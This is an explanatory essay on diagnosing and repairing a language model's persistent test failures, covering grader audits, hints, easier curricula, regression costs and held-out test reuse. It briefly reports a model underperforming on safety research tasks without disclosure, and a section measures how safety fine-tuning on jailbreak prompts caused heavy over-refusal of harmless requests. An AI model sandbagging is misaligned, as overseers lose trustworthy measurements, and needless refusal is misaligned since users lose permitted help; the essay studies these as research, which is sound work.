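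One easy check is to run the grader on answers whose quality the team already knows. Zhang and colleagues trust a benchmark's grader on a task only if it accepts the reference solution, rejects deliberately damaged versions of it, and gives the same verdicts when they repeat the run. This catches crashes, flaky tests and some lenient graders. It wouldn't catch the over-strict tests in the pyreverse task, because they accept the developers' solution. To expose an over-strict test, the team needs a second correct solution that differs from the reference.

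Sometimes a failure comes from both the model and the test. In an AutoFA example that Park recounts, GLM-5.3 had to extend a small scripting language so that it could replace one character in a piece of text. The language already used position −1 to read the last character, but the task didn't specify what should happen when someone writes to that position, even though the hidden tests checked that case. The model made it an error because the language treats lists that way. It later wrote a test that required the last character to change, then deleted the test because it contradicted this rule.

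NVIDIA counts this as a failure by the model, though a strict reviewer could call the task underspecified. NVIDIA's view seems fairer, because the existing code pointed to the right behavior and the model discarded its own evidence. OpenAI made a similar distinction in its audit of SWE-Bench Pro. Its agents could read the surrounding code to separate gaps that a programmer could fill by studying the project from requirements that nobody could have inferred.

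Even when the model is clearly at fault, the obvious training data may be the wrong kind. In another AutoFA example, the question is which line on a chart always stays above the others. The model detected that the blue line overtakes the yellow one, so no line qualifies, but it reasoned that the answer to a benchmark question is usually a line and answered yellow on all three attempts. Answering by convention in this way accounted for 21% of the failures on CharXiv. NVIDIA suspects that the model's training data rarely had "none" as the correct answer. If so, training on more ordinary chart questions would help little, and the model needs examples whose correct answer is "none".

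NVIDIA's *Diagnose Results*, a guide to a related tool, lists fine-tuning as one of four possible remedies for a group of failures. The other three leave the model unchanged: repairing the grader, changing the prompt, and changing the software that connects the model to its tools.

Because a failure list is short, the team can check it carefully. With six reviewers per task, as in the audit of SWE-bench Verified, it would need 240 reviews for its 40 persistent failures, compared with 3,000 for the full test. After fixing the faulty graders and tasks, the team can rerun the original model on those items and remove any it now passes from the training list.

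## Can a model learn from a failure it never overcomes?

Suppose the audit finds that 20 of the team's 40 persistent failures come from broken tests. The other 20 tests are sound, but the model fails all 64 further attempts at each, so GRPO has no successes to reinforce. Verma describes a training run in which the reward stayed at exactly 0.000 for 156 steps because the task was far too hard for the model. The remedy was to use an easier task, increase the difficulty gradually, and check before training that some groups of attempts contained both successes and failures.

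Easier practice helps with only some of the tests a model always fails. It won't teach the model a fact it has no way of working out, for example, or make the model larger.

### Four causes of total failure

A model may keep failing a test because it lacks a fact, such as a bank's rule that every month counts as 30 days when calculating interest. It may know the facts but lack the skill to combine them, or be too small to learn that skill from any reasonable amount of training. It may also be able to do the task but not do it properly. For example, in November 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its models had underperformed on some safety research tasks without saying so.

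| Cause | A sign of it | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | The model passes once it has the relevant facts | Provide the facts during use, or train on text that contains them |
| Missing skill | It has the facts and manages some steps, but not the whole task | Worked solutions, or practice that produces some successes |
| Too little capacity | Training fails, but the same training works on a larger model | A larger model, or tools that do part of the work |
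| Unwillingness | It does better on equally hard tasks with a different purpose | Find and change the training or instructions behind the reluctance |

Whether a failure shows missing knowledge or a broken test depends on what the model is for. A model that the bank's own staff will use needs the 30-day rule, but a general mathematics test that requires the rule without stating it is broken.

### Supplying the missing knowledge

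Tian and colleagues tested for missing knowledge by supplying it. They assembled 15 office tasks, such as adding up the cost of a product's parts, that depend on rules or methods set out in a short document. Claude Opus 4.8 attempted each task five times with the document and five times without it, using the same instructions. It passed 51 of 75 attempts with the document and none of the 75 without it.

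Opus's results depended on the document's content. In the parts task, Opus passed all five attempts with the correct version. It failed all five when the researchers changed the overhead rate from 12% to 15% and altered two other rules.

With the documents, Opus passed eight tasks on all five attempts, four on some attempts and three on none, so the three it never passed must have involved more than missing knowledge. Some of the documents also contain code for difficult calculations, so they supplied some skill as well as facts.

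These tasks were meant to be impossible without the document, so we can't use them to estimate how often missing knowledge explains ordinary failures. Tian and colleagues also analyzed published results from τ²-bench, a test of customer service agents, in which models handled telecom problems with and without a manual. Each model failed some tasks on all four attempts without the manual. With it, GPT-4.1 passed 53% of its failed tasks and o4-mini passed 57%. The models might have passed a few of those on a second set of attempts without the manual.

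Reinforcement learning is a poor way to teach an arbitrary fact. A model that has never seen the 12% rate would have to guess it before GRPO could reinforce it. Supervised fine-tuning could teach the rate from examples, but the developers would have to retrain the model whenever the company changed the rate. Putting the rate in the prompt is usually simpler.

The researchers also checked whether a model that fails a task despite having the document has understood the document. Qwen3.6-Plus succeeded in 20 conversations at tasks it had failed in a software environment. In each conversation, the researchers first asked it to recite the rules, and it did so without mistakes. More training on the rules would therefore have been pointless. The failures more likely came from trouble finding files, using tools or formatting the output.

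### Trying a small amount of training

If a model still fails with all the facts in front of it, a little more training can help to show why. In *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (2019), Liu, Schwartz and Smith proposed this method for "challenge" datasets, which researchers write to expose weaknesses in language models. They train a model further on a small number of challenge examples, then test it on new challenge examples and on the original test set.

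If a model does well on both the original test and the challenge test after fine-tuning on challenge examples, its earlier training data probably lacked variety, and more examples of the missing kind should help. If it still does badly on the challenge test, the weakness lies deeper in the model. If its score on the original test falls, the two datasets conflict in some way, perhaps because one answer is much more common in the challenge set or because the challenge set's labels have quirks.

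In *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021), researchers took a model that judges statements about tables and trained it on 100 to 300 altered examples. It improved on other altered examples but got worse on the original tests.

The team could write variants of its 20 sound failures, train a copy of the model on some of them, and compare it with the original model on the rest. If a few dozen examples bring a large gain, the model probably had most of the ability already, since so little training is unlikely to teach a difficult skill from scratch. The model may also have been unwilling to do the tasks before, or may not have learned the answer format. A poor result is harder to interpret, because the model may be too small or the team may have used too few examples or the wrong training method.

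*Pioneer Agent* (Atreja, White and colleagues, 2026) automates a similar diagnosis for small models already in use. An AI agent groups a model's failures and runs extra tests to confirm each weakness. It tries to determine whether the failures come from problems with the data, limits of the model or wrong labels, then retrains the model. In seven simulated deployments, the system improved or preserved performance every time, while naive retraining lowered it by up to 43 points. The agent also adds contrasting examples and replays older training data, so we can't credit the diagnosis alone for these results.

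### When the model may be too small

In *Limits of Difficulty Scaling*, Yadav, Yadav and Goyal (2026) argue that small models can't make good use of hard problems. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters on MATH, whose problems have difficulty levels from 1 to 5. After a short round of supervised fine-tuning, they trained each model with GRPO either on all five levels or only on levels 1 to 3. The table shows accuracy on the two hardest levels, averaged over four subjects.

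| Model | Level 4, trained on 1–5 | Level 4, trained on 1–3 | Level 5, trained on 1–5 | Level 5, trained on 1–3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 9.7% | 10.5% | 4.1% | 5.5% |
| 1.5B | 24.9% | 29.0% | 12.5% | 14.9% |
| 3B | 36.7% | 38.1% | 18.9% | 19.0% |

Training without the hard problems gave better scores on hard problems, most clearly at 1.5B, and took about 45% as many steps. To check whether the smaller dataset explained the improvement, the researchers trained the 1.5B model on a random sample of all five levels, the same size as levels 1 to 3. It did worse than the model trained on the full set.

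The evidence is weaker than the pattern suggests. About two thirds of the 4.1-point gap on level 4 comes from geometry, where accuracy rose from 12.0% to 23.2%, while accuracy on number theory didn't change. The results also appear to come from single training runs. And the 1.5B model solved about one in eight level 5 problems after training on everything, so its failure at that level wasn't total.

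The grading may have contributed too. Yadav and colleagues gave a wrong answer at level 5 a reward of −2.3 and an answer that the grader couldn't read a reward of −6. If all four attempts at a problem failed and one was unreadable, GRPO would reinforce the three readable wrong answers. Hard problems could therefore produce a training signal that had little to do with mathematics. The researchers also limited answers to 768 tokens, and the 1.5B model gave no readable answer to 18.1% of level 5 problems. The length limit may explain some of the failures that seem to come from the model's limited capacity.

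Yadav and colleagues mostly used LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model, but training all the parameters of the smallest model gave a similar result. They used only standard academic datasets, and they say the trend would probably reverse for models with 70 billion parameters or more. Their results are a reason to test a larger model before concluding that a set of problems is useless for training.

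### Hints and worked solutions

A model can be fairly good at every step of a task and still almost never complete it. *E3-TIR* (2026) gives the example of an agent that makes the right tool call half the time. If a task needs ten correct calls in a row, the agent succeeds in about 0.1% of attempts, so only about one in 128 groups of eight attempts would contain a success.

Now suppose someone supplies the first seven steps. The agent has three left, so its pass rate is 12.5% and about two thirds of the groups contain a success. If training then raises its accuracy on those three steps to 90% each, its unaided pass rate on the whole task rises from 0.1% to about 0.6%. That is still low, but the next hint can supply fewer steps.

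In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) tried hints on 256 mathematics problems that Qwen3-4B had failed in all 128 attempts. For each problem, they looked for the shortest opening section of a human-written solution that let the model succeed at least once. They then trained the model with GRPO on equal numbers of problems with and without these hints. The model had to continue from the human text but didn't have to imitate it.

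For comparison, they fine-tuned the model to imitate the complete solutions, and they also tried adding 1,000 easier problems. The table shows the success rate for a single attempt without hints.

| Training | The 256 hard problems | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 48.1% | 29.1% |
| GRPO on hard problems | 13.6% | 49.6% | 31.0% |
| GRPO with hints | 15.5% | 53.1% | 37.8% |
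| Imitation of full solutions | 2.0% | 33.9% | 24.5% |
| GRPO plus 1,000 easy problems | 2.2% | 61.9% | 37.0% |
| GRPO with hints plus 1,000 easy problems | 14.0% | 62.0% | 40.5% |

Plain GRPO did surprisingly well on problems that the model had supposedly never solved. The untrained model now passed 0.6% of attempts (first row), which helps explain this. Many of the pass rates must have been very low rather than zero, so a long training run could still produce an occasional success. Hints helped more with the range of problems solved, raising the share of hard problems solved at least once in 16 attempts from 32.9% to 42.5%.

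The model trained on the hard problems in the table, so its scores on the two competitions are better evidence of general improvement. Hints raised the HMMT score by 6.8 points over plain GRPO. But on AIME, adding easy problems helped far more than adding hints, and hints made almost no difference once the easy problems were included. A team that cares about overall accuracy might gain little from trying to fix its model's hardest failures.

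Qu and colleagues think learning from hints carries over to unaided attempts because the model often restates and reworks the steps it is given, and so learns how to reach them by itself. When they told it not to repeat any part of the hint, it did better on problems with hints but worse on problems without them.

Imitating full solutions worked badly here. Human solutions are written for people, in a different style from the model's long chains of reasoning. The model memorized the solutions after many passes through them, and after fewer passes it could no longer reason reliably in either style. This result applies only to imitating unsuitable solutions like these. *Learning What Reinforcement Learning Can't* (2025) limits imitation to the hardest questions, alternating reinforcement learning with short rounds of fine-tuning on worked solutions to them.

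Other methods change where the hint comes from or where it goes. *Placing Puzzle Pieces Where They Matter* (2026) gives the hint at the step where the model gets stuck, since the first half of a solution may be routine work it can already do. The hints are then gradually withdrawn. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) starts new attempts partway through correct solutions collected earlier, without training the model to copy them. This method still requires a person or a model to have solved the problem once.

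### Easier problems first

Qu and colleagues found that adding 1,000 easy problems almost eliminated progress on the hard ones. They attribute this to interference, in which training keeps improving the model on problems it can already solve rather than on the others. Yet Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, found that adding easier problems was the only approach that worked.

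The task is a puzzle in which ten paths, each ten points long, lead out from a center. The model has to find the path to a given endpoint. A 1.5-billion-parameter model never solved it, and its success rate was still zero after training with each of four reinforcement learning methods. Two of the methods score individual steps by how much they raise the chance of eventual success, but if every continuation fails, that chance is zero before and after each step, so every step scores zero.

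Adding an equal number of puzzles with five paths of five points solved the problem without changing the training method. Smaller puzzles didn't always help. When the puzzles had only two paths, the model learned to check two paths and then answer. When the paths had two points each, it learned to look up the answer and never practiced backtracking. Mixing all the sizes worked, which is useful when developers can't tell in advance which size will help.

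A model trained only on the five-by-five puzzles also solved about 65% of the ten-by-ten ones, so most of the improvement came from material other than the failed items. Prakash and Buvanesh caution that they studied a single artificial task and that the result may not extend to mathematics or programming.

The two experiments are compatible if easy problems help only when they exercise the same skill as the hard ones. Qu and colleagues trained on one hard problem paired with one easy problem. A closely related easy problem sped up learning slightly, while an unrelated one slowed it down, though both were about equally easy. Even related problems may help only a little. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) compared training on 1,012 chains, each containing easy, medium and hard versions of the same programming task, with training on unrelated problems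 of the same difficulty. The chains brought modest gains when training moved strictly from easy to hard, and less consistent gains otherwise.

*Asking the Right Questions* (2026) examined the easier problems that best helped a model with 100 competition problems and found five kinds: those that used smaller numbers, covered a special case, asked for a general formula, asked for an intermediate result, or required the same technique on a different question.

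*Cog-DRIFT* (Chen, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) keeps the problem and changes the form of the answer. Each problem starts as a multiple-choice question with four options. Once the model gets it right in at least half its attempts, the problem moves to ten options, then to an answer with some digits missing, and finally to its original form. The model has to write out the answer itself, not just an option's letter.

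The researchers began with 8,922 problems that Qwen3-4B had failed 64 times. GPT-5.4 judged only 5,922 of these complete and answerable, so broken problems could explain many of the failures. They trained on the 958 problems for which GPT-5.4's most common answer matched the reference answer.

The new method raised accuracy on the hard problems from zero to 10.1% for Qwen and from zero to 8.6% for Llama 3.2 3B. GRPO on the original questions raised Qwen to 6.4% but left Llama at zero. Qwen's AIME 2024 score fell from 46.9% to 31.9% after GRPO, but rose to 51.7% with the new method.

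Some of the gains on the hard problems may come from memorization, because the correct answer appears among the options during training. Results on other tests are mixed. Llama's score on GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, rose from 15.3% to 23.3%, but its AIME scores hardly changed. Practice at choosing between options may explain some of the GPQA gain.

### Partial credit and corrected attempts

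Programming problems offer another way to learn from a problem the model never solves, because a program can pass some test cases without passing all of them. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) used puzzles from an old computer game, rewritten in a programming language invented for the experiment so that no model could have seen the solutions. In one family of puzzles, Qwen3-4B failed all 128 attempts.

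The model learned nothing when the researchers rewarded only fully correct programs. When they instead rewarded the share of test cases passed, the reward rose for about 100 steps and then stalled, with almost no program passing every case. But this partial progress was enough for the model to learn from when they switched back to rewarding only fully correct programs. For about 450 steps after the switch, fewer than 1% of programs succeeded. Then the model found a working strategy, and its success rate climbed quickly to nearly 100%, including on puzzles it hadn't trained on.

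A team watching the average reward could easily have stopped too early. Unlike in Verma's run, a few attempts succeeded. Each step included 768 attempts, so a 0.5% success rate would provide about four correct programs to reinforce. Developers should therefore count successes instead of relying on a rounded average before giving up on a run.

Partial credit didn't work on a harder family of puzzles. The model's partial-credit score rose slightly and leveled off, and the model never produced a full solution. Sun and colleagues also tried practice on easier puzzles instead of partial credit. Pattern-matching puzzles prepared the model for the target family, which also involves finding patterns, but equally difficult puzzles about treating colors as numbers did not.

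A model can also use a failed attempt as the starting point for a better one. In *Learning from Failures*, Ren, Lou and colleagues (2026) show the model a problem together with its own wrong answer and have it try again eight times. They reward correct revisions and train the model on these attempts alongside ordinary ones. A solution with an error in the last line is easier to correct than one that went wrong at the start, so this method can distinguish between failures that GRPO treats alike. The researchers also show the model some correct answers and penalize it for changing them to wrong ones, to protect what it already does well.

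On six mathematics tests, this raised Qwen3-4B's average score to 64.4%, compared with 59.8% for ordinary GRPO. The revisions double the number of attempts, so a fairer comparison is GRPO with 16 attempts per problem, which reached 61.1%. The method doesn't solve the problem of zero pass rates, because if every revision also fails, there is still nothing to reinforce. Ren and colleagues give priority to problems that the model sometimes solves. The method is better suited to items that hints, easier versions or partial credit have already brought within reach.

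## Does the repair hold outside the test, and what does it cost?

Suppose that after training, the model passes most of the 20 sound items it used to fail. The team still has to find out how far the improvement extends and whether anything else got worse. It should test the model on the training items, on new items of the same kind, on different kinds of items that need the same ability, and on everything the model could already do.

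For the leap-year weakness, new items of the same kind would ask about other dates. For agents, these items can be sibling tasks, which keep the trigger of a failure and change the details. Items of a different kind might ask the model to plan staff shifts across the end of February or find a bug in a calendar program.

The numbers in this table are invented, to show how a successful repair can leave a model worse overall.

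| What the team tests | Share of users' requests | Passed before | Passed after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 20 trained items | – | 0% | 90% |
| New questions about days between dates | 2% | 10% | 60% |
| Other tasks that involve dates | 8% | 50% | 52% |
| Everything else | 90% | 80% | 77% |
| All requests | 100% | 76.2% | 74.7% |

Scores on the trained items rise by 90 points, and the improvement carries over well to new questions of the same kind. But these gains add only 1.2 points to the overall pass rate, so a loss of more than 1.3 points on everything else would leave the overall rate lower than before.

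A loss like this is easy to miss because it is spread thinly over many kinds of request. On a test of 500 items, the difference between two scores near 80% can have a standard deviation of about 2.6 points, so a three-point drop could be due to chance. Testing both models on the same items, with several attempts at each, makes the comparison more precise.

### Gains that reverse

Atreja and colleagues built Pioneer Agent, an automated system that repeatedly retrains a model on what it still gets wrong. They report that performance typically improved over the first two to four rounds, then fell as the model overfitted to increasingly narrow slices of data. The number of useful rounds varied, and on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, Llama 3.2 3B scored highest in the sixth of 11 rounds.

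A strong model has more room to get worse. Qwen3-8B answered 91.7% of the ARC-Challenge questions correctly before any training, 87.8% after the first round and eventually 93.3%, so stopping after one round would have left a worse model. The agent started this run from a description of the task, not a list of failures, so the initial drop is a risk of fine-tuning in general.

Another run started from the failures of a small classifier, which had sorted 2,999 user requests into 30 categories and got 453 wrong, often by confusing similar categories such as changing the language and asking for a translation. The agent wrote 1,254 training examples, combining corrected failures with contrasting requests from the confused categories. The retrained classifier got 450 of the 453 right (99.3%) and still got 197 of 198 previously correct requests right.

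The agent then added 17 examples aimed at two of the three remaining errors. Accuracy on the 453 requests fell to 98.5%, which means about four more errors, and the agent went back to the earlier version.

The 99.3% accuracy is weak evidence of accuracy on new requests, because the training set included corrected versions of the failures that the agent used for testing. Atreja and colleagues also compare different sets of requests when they describe the result as a rise from 84.9% to 99.3%. The first figure covers all 2,999 requests, and the second covers only the 453 failures, where accuracy started at zero.

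Pioneer Agent rejects a new model that gets more than two previously correct answers wrong. With 198 answers to check, this rule catches large losses better than small ones. A model that has lost 3% of its earlier successes would pass about 6% of the time, while one that has lost 1% would pass about 68% of the time. The rule also suits classifiers better than models that sample their answers, because sampling can make an unchanged model miss a few items by chance.

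Repairing one kind of error can cause the opposite kind. When the agent trained a spam filter, adding examples of missed spam made the filter flag more ordinary messages, so the agent had to add difficult ordinary messages to correct it. This worked after three rounds totaling 55 examples, but only because the agent measured both kinds of error.

### Why a higher average can mean losses on some items

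Liu (2026) proves in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards can't raise a model's average success rate without lowering its success rate on at least one problem.

Liu treats the model as a mixture of solution strategies. On each attempt, the model picks one strategy at random, with the same probabilities for every problem. Training changes these probabilities but not the strategies.

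Suppose a test has 60 problems that only algebra can solve and 20 that only a diagram can solve, and each strategy always works on its own problems. A model that uses each strategy half the time passes every problem 50% of the time. Algebra is rewarded more often because it solves more problems, so training might raise its probability to 80%. The model's average pass rate then rises from 50% to 65%, but its pass rate on the diagram problems falls to 20% while its pass rate on the algebra problems rises to 80%.

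Some loss is unavoidable here. If each diagram problem counts three times, both strategies are worth 60 points, so every mixture of the two has an expected total of 60. If the model does better on one kind of problem, it must do worse on the other. Liu proves that, in general, a gain without any loss is impossible if and only if we can give every problem a positive weight so that all the strategies have the same weighted total. Such weights always exist when each strategy can solve some problems that no other strategy can.

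The loss becomes visible when the model gets several attempts at each problem. This table continues the example.

| Attempts per problem | Solved at least once, before training | Solved at least once, after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 65% |
| 2 | 75% | 81% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 86.6% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 97.3% |

Training on failures can reverse the same trade-off. If the team trains the model further on only the 20 diagram problems until it uses both strategies equally again, success on those problems rises from 20% to 50%, but the average over all 80 falls from 65% to 50%.

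The theorem doesn't apply if one strategy is at least as good as the others on every problem, because the model can switch to it without doing worse on any of them. The theorem can also fail if a general strategy nearly matches the specialized ones on their own problems. Liu gives an example in which such a strategy replaces two specialized strategies without lowering success on any problem.

A more serious limitation is that Liu's model can't learn a new strategy or choose one to suit the problem. A real language model might learn to recognize when a diagram would help, and then improve on both kinds of problem. Liu's conclusion that reinforcement can't widen the range of problems a model can solve depends on keeping the strategies fixed. The theorem is better read as an explanation of how losses arise than as proof that every real training run causes them.

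Published results give modest support to the concern that fine-tuning can make a model worse at some problems. Liu compares Qwen2.5-7B's scores on Omni-MATH, a mathematics benchmark, before and after GRPO. With one attempt per problem, the trained model led by 14.9 percentage points. With 64 attempts its lead was 3.0 points, and with 256 it trailed by 0.8. That deficit is small enough to be chance, and on another benchmark, MATH500, the trained model never fell behind. Averages like these don't show which problems got worse, so a team would need to compare pass rates problem by problem to find out.

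### When a safety repair causes too many refusals

The usual downside of safety training is over-refusal, where the model turns down harmless requests. Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) measured over-refusal in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* after training two Llama models on harmful requests that the models had wrongly answered.

The researchers gave each model 5,000 jailbreak prompts, which wrap a harmful request in a role-play or a hypothetical story. The model answered each prompt 64 times, and three other models judged whether the answers were harmful. For the 8-billion-parameter model, 2,388 prompts drew a harmful answer on some attempts but not all. The researchers fine-tuned the model on the half of these prompts that drew harmful answers most often, training it to imitate one of its own safe answers to each prompt.

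They also trained copies on a random half of the 2,388 prompts and on an equal number of plain harmless prompts. In two further versions, they added an equal number of look-alikes, which have the form of a jailbreak but ask for nothing harmful. The table shows results for the 8-billion-parameter model on separate test prompts.

| Training data | Jailbreaks that succeeded | Harmless look-alikes refused | Plain harmless requests refused |
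|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 22.4% | 4.5% |
| Plain harmless prompts | 12.8% | 32.4% | 4.7% |
| Hardest half of the failures | 2.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% |
| Random half of the failures | 3.1% | 78.6% | 35.7% |
| Hardest half and look-alikes | 5.1% | 49.0% | 14.3% |
| Random half and look-alikes | 7.9% | 30.0% | 16.7% |

Training on the failures alone prevented most of the jailbreaks, but the model also began refusing about a third of plain harmless requests. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 requests are jailbreaks and the other 990 are plain and harmless. At the rates in the table, training on the hardest half would prevent about one harmful answer and cause about 270 needless refusals. Whether that is acceptable depends on how dangerous the harmful answer would be, but a team that tested only jailbreaks would not discover the needless refusals.

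The side effect was even worse in the smaller model, which has 3 billion parameters. Successful jailbreaks fell from 20.1% to 1.1%, but refusals of plain harmless requests rose from 5.1% to 55.1%.

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) argues that harmless features of the training prompts become associated with refusal, so the model later refuses harmless requests that share them. For example, if every role-play in the training data ends in a refusal, the model may learn to refuse role-plays. Adding ordinary harmless prompts to the training data can still leave severe over-refusal on requests close in meaning to the harmful ones, which is a reason to add harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

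In the Llama experiment, adding harmless look-alikes to the training data recovered much of the lost helpfulness, but both models still refused far more harmless requests than before. Choosing the hardest failures didn't clearly help. Among the versions with look-alikes, the one trained on the hardest half allowed fewer jailbreaks than the one trained on a random half (5.1% versus 7.9%) but refused many more harmless look-alikes (49.0% versus 30.0%).

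These results come from one family of models, and nearly all the failures were intermittent. Even the hardest half included prompts that drew a harmful answer in only about one attempt in ten. Only five of the 5,000 prompts drew a harmful answer from the larger model every time, and the researchers dropped them because there was no safe answer to imitate.

The wording of the training answers also matters. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) found that training on the reasons for a refusal, without the refusal statement, reduced false refusals. This did not consistently make models more willing to answer harmful requests on four additional safety benchmarks. Kutasov and colleagues also got better results with Claude by teaching reasons, although they studied misconduct by agents, not refusals.

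### How choosing training data uses up a test

A test covers only a sample of the situations a model will face, so it is no longer a held-out test once developers use its results to choose training material.

Suppose a model has 100 weaknesses, all equally common in use, and the test covers 20 of them. The team reads the failures, writes new training material and fixes all 20. The failures on the test disappear, but 80% of the failures in use remain. The test now badly overstates how reliable the model is, even though every repair is genuine and no test item entered the training set.

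*BAITBENCH* (2026), a study of shortcuts that AI agents take in machine-learning tasks, distinguishes three ways that information from a test can reach a model: related examples can end up in both the training set and the test, training examples can be near-duplicates of test items, or developers can query the same held-out test repeatedly. Searching the training data for copied test items would not detect repeated queries.

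*The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) introduces the underlying statistical problem with a cartoon about jelly beans. If researchers test enough colors for a link with acne, one color will eventually seem to cause it. At the usual 5% threshold, testing 20 colors that have no effect gives a 64% chance of at least one false discovery.

The problem gets worse when each result influences the next decision, which is called adaptive overfitting. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues demonstrate it with pure noise in *Guilt Free Data Reuse*, an overview of two papers from 2015. They generated 10,000 random variables and random labels, so no classifier could truly do better than 50%. They kept variables that seemed to correlate with the labels in both the training data and a held-out set, then combined 500 of them into a classifier. It scored over 63% on the held-out set but did no better than guessing on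 fresh data.

A little luck in each decision is enough to produce this result. A variable with a chance correlation of 0.015 classifies only about 50.6% of the held-out examples correctly, but 500 such variables voting together reach about 63%. In the same way, a team can reach an impressive score through many small choices about training data that each help slightly on its test by luck.

Pioneer Agent's rise from 91.7% to 93.3% on ARC-Challenge could be due to chance, because the agent compared 13 rounds on the same validation questions and kept the best. If 13 models all had a true accuracy of 91.7% and their errors were independent, the best would score about 93.8% on average on a 500-question test. Real models tend to miss the same questions, which makes the effect smaller, but only a fresh test could confirm that the rise was real.

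Using fresh data for every decision avoids the problem but requires data in proportion to the number of decisions. Dwork and colleagues therefore designed an algorithm that reveals less about a held-out set. It compares a model's accuracy on the training data with its accuracy on the held-out data. If the two are close, it reports only the training figure. If they differ, it reports the held-out figure with random noise added, and it stops answering after a set number of these noisy reports. In the experiment with random data, this prevented the false result.

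This method can't protect test items used for diagnosis, because a team that reads the model's failures one by one learns far more about the test than it would from a single noisy score. It could help with a separate test that the team uses repeatedly to compare training sets.

### Practice at the form of a test

A training method aimed at some tests can also raise scores on others that share their format. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, examined this across 56 language models. They use "training on the test task" for any use of knowledge about a test during training, including choosing general training data by its effect on benchmark scores. They show that this can make comparisons between models misleading, though they don't consider it cheating.

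With the same amount of pretraining computation, models trained after November 2023 beat older ones by about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same data, about 100,000 multiple-choice examples for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. The older models improved much more, and the difference between the two groups was no longer significant.

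The original difference probably arose because the newer models had become better at answering questions in MMLU's multiple-choice format, not because they had memorized test questions. On two other benchmarks, the newer models had no apparent advantage until the researchers rewrote the questions in that format. This is a real improvement for users who ask multiple-choice questions, but it is little evidence of improvement in other uses.

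Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) later extended the comparison to 61 models and 24 benchmarks in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. Different benchmarks often rank the same models in contradictory orders, but the rankings agreed much more closely when every model received the same fine-tuning for a benchmark before taking it.

A team that trains a model on its failures faces the same difficulty on a smaller scale. If the new examples copy the test's format, the trained model may beat the original only because it has had more training on that format. The team therefore needs some tests in a different format, and a comparison model that has had the same amount of training on the original format.

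### Splitting the failures

To find out whether the failures are a better guide than other data, the team can split them at random into two halves before anyone reads them, then study one half and keep the other sealed. It should keep items with a common source, such as questions about the same document, in the same half. Otherwise the sealed half may contain near-copies of items the team has studied.

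The team reads only the open half of the failures, diagnoses their causes, and writes training material. It keeps the other half sealed until training is over. Before training begins, it also collects tests that need the same abilities in different situations, and a broad sample of tasks the model already does well.

It then compares the resulting model with three others. All the trained models need the same starting point, training method, and amounts of data and computation, and their example answers should come from the same source.

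| Comparison model | What it means if the model trained on the open half does better |
|---|---|
| Original model, tested again without training | The improvement is more than chance recovery |
| Trained on a random sample | Studying the failures helped more than general practice |
| Trained on mid-range items | The failures were better targets than items the model sometimes passes |

To show that targeting helps, targeted training has to be compared with ordinary training as well as with no training. In one experiment by Atreja and colleagues, a model solved 56.6% of a set of mathematics problems before training and 72.2% after Pioneer Agent retrained it on selected material. Training on ordinary clean problems reached 71.2%, which accounts for all but one point of the 15.6-point gain. That point is about six of the 572 test problems and could easily be chance.

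The Llama safety experiment raises a similar concern. After the 3-billion-parameter model was trained on harmless prompts containing no jailbreaks, its rate of successful jailbreaks fell from 20.1% to 11.8%. Without that comparison, a team training on selected failures would have credited the whole reduction it saw to its selection.

The sealed half is the most direct test of whether a repair extends beyond the failures that prompted it. If the model improves on the open half but not on the sealed half, it may have memorized answers or learned something too narrow. The failures may also have had unrelated causes, so studying one half couldn't have helped with the other. If the model improves on both halves but not on the unlike tests, it has learned to handle that kind of item but hasn't improved more widely. If it improves on all of these but gets worse at what it did well before, the team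 has to weigh the gain against the loss by the share of users' requests each affects.

Twenty sound failures are too few for this design, since only ten would go into the sealed half. If training on random data fixed 20% of the sealed failures and training guided by the open half fixed 40%, the difference would be two items against four, which could easily be chance. Detecting a difference of this size four times out of five takes about 80 sealed failures, or 160 sound failures in total. The team found 20 sound failures per 500 items, so it would have to test the model on about 4,000 items.

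The team can halve that number by running the experiment twice. It trains one model on material from the first half of the failures and tests it on the second, then starts again from the original model and swaps the halves. Each failure is used once as a test item, so 80 are enough. Different people, or separate runs of the same automated method, should write the two sets of material, so that knowledge of one half doesn't influence the training data for the other. Each kind of training also needs several runs, because chance differences between runs can be as large as the effect.

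The team should open the sealed results only after it has finalized the training data and decided how to judge the outcome. If it reads the remaining failures and trains again, it needs newly collected failures for the next test.
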